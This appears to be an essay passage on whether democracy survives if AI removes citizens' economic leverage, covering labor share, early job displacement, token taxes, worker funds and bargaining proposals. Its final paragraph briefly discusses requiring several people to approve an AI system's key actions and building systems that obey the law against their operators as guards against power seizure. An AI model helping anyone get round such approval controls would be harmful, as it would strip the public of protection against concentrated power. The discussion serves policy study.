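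The record of rich democracies is reassuring, but all of them also needed millions of workers, so we can't tell from it whether their wealth or their dependence on workers protected them. Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks laws, elections and the threat of strikes could survive on paper but stop having much effect. Money already buys a good deal of political influence. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a possible feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality.

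Abundance could make concessions cheap. If AI raised output in the example from 100 to 1,000, the 25 that voters took would fall from 25 percent of output to 2.5 percent. Elites might gladly pay that much to avoid trouble, but they could pay it in grants and still keep the vote to themselves, just as the apartheid government raised African pensions before Africans could vote. In another chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine doubt that wealth would satisfy rulers, because neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, allows that AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, and treats the breakdown of democracy as an unlikely but very serious risk.

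People who own machines can live off them without a job. Boix thinks AI might become so cheap that almost anyone could run a small automated business, though a few companies might instead end up owning nearly everything. He suggests giving each person some capital at birth, paid for by a tax on robots. Owners could spend only the returns, and only as adults, so nobody could sell their share in a bad year. This would protect people's incomes, but they would still need courts and a government willing to defend their shares.

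Some human work may also stay in demand. *Extreme power concentration* mentions legally protected professions, such as medicine, and services where customers want a human, such as care work. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers, but that governments would have no financial reason to pay for schools. This assumes that parents could not get schools through their votes or their own money. Still, a job gives its holder leverage over a ruler only if the ruler suffers when the work stops, and a nurses' strike would mostly hurt patients.

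How fast AI replaces people matters too. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, wages may keep rising if automation is slow enough that there is always enough work for people, but they collapse if machines can do every task.

### How much work AI does in 2026

Employers still depend heavily on people. In the United States, workers received about 64 percent of national income for decades after the Second World War and 58 percent from the mid-1980s. *Extreme power concentration* puts labor's share of GDP at about 55 percent in 2026. The decline began long before today's AI. A strike would probably stop a larger share of output than workers receive, because a few technicians can halt an expensive factory.

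The first signs of replacement have appeared among beginners and programmers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 study that found a relative decline in employment of about 16 percent among young people in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Drago and Laine noted in 2025 that AI's progress in programming was already weakening the bargaining power that had won programmers their perks. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that predictions of which occupations are vulnerable vary widely between models.

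Workers could also lose leverage before employment figures show it. A company that prefers human staff might still be able to give their work to AI during a two-week strike, much as Israeli employers could use foreign workers when the crossings closed. Its workers would keep their jobs but lose much of their bargaining power.

### Proposals to act while people still have leverage

One group of proposals would strengthen workers while employers still need them. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes that employers disclose how they use AI and consult or negotiate with their staff before introducing it. It also proposes seats for workers on company boards, and a fund that each worker could take from job to job and spend on training, legal help or union membership. Bell and Korinek recommend stronger unions, an end to tax rules that favor machines over workers,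 and limits on the political influence of wealthy interests. Bargaining rights would lose much of their value if employers stopped needing workers, so unions would do well to use them early to win something that lasts longer, such as shares in the company.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. The country where the customer used the model would collect the money, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while governments still have a reason to care about citizens' needs, and they compare the danger to life in oil states. They overstate the comparison when they write that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman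 live in abject poverty.

A token tax could pay for pensions and schools, but it would not make the government need its citizens. A government funded by token taxes would resemble one funded by oil. The tax would protect people better if the law gave each person a fixed share of the revenue, as long as people still had enough power to defend that law.

Bouzid (2026) hopes that society as a whole can take over the role of striking workers. AI companies need data, computing power and legal permission to operate, and the public could withhold these until it received a share of the wealth. But the public would have to act through a government, so this leverage depends on people still controlling one.

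*Extreme power concentration* suggests keeping power hard to seize by requiring several people to approve an AI system's most important actions and by building systems that follow the law even when their operators do not. A robot soldier that refused an illegal order would restore some of the protection that human soldiers have provided. This would work only if the ruler could not retrain the robot or rewrite the law.
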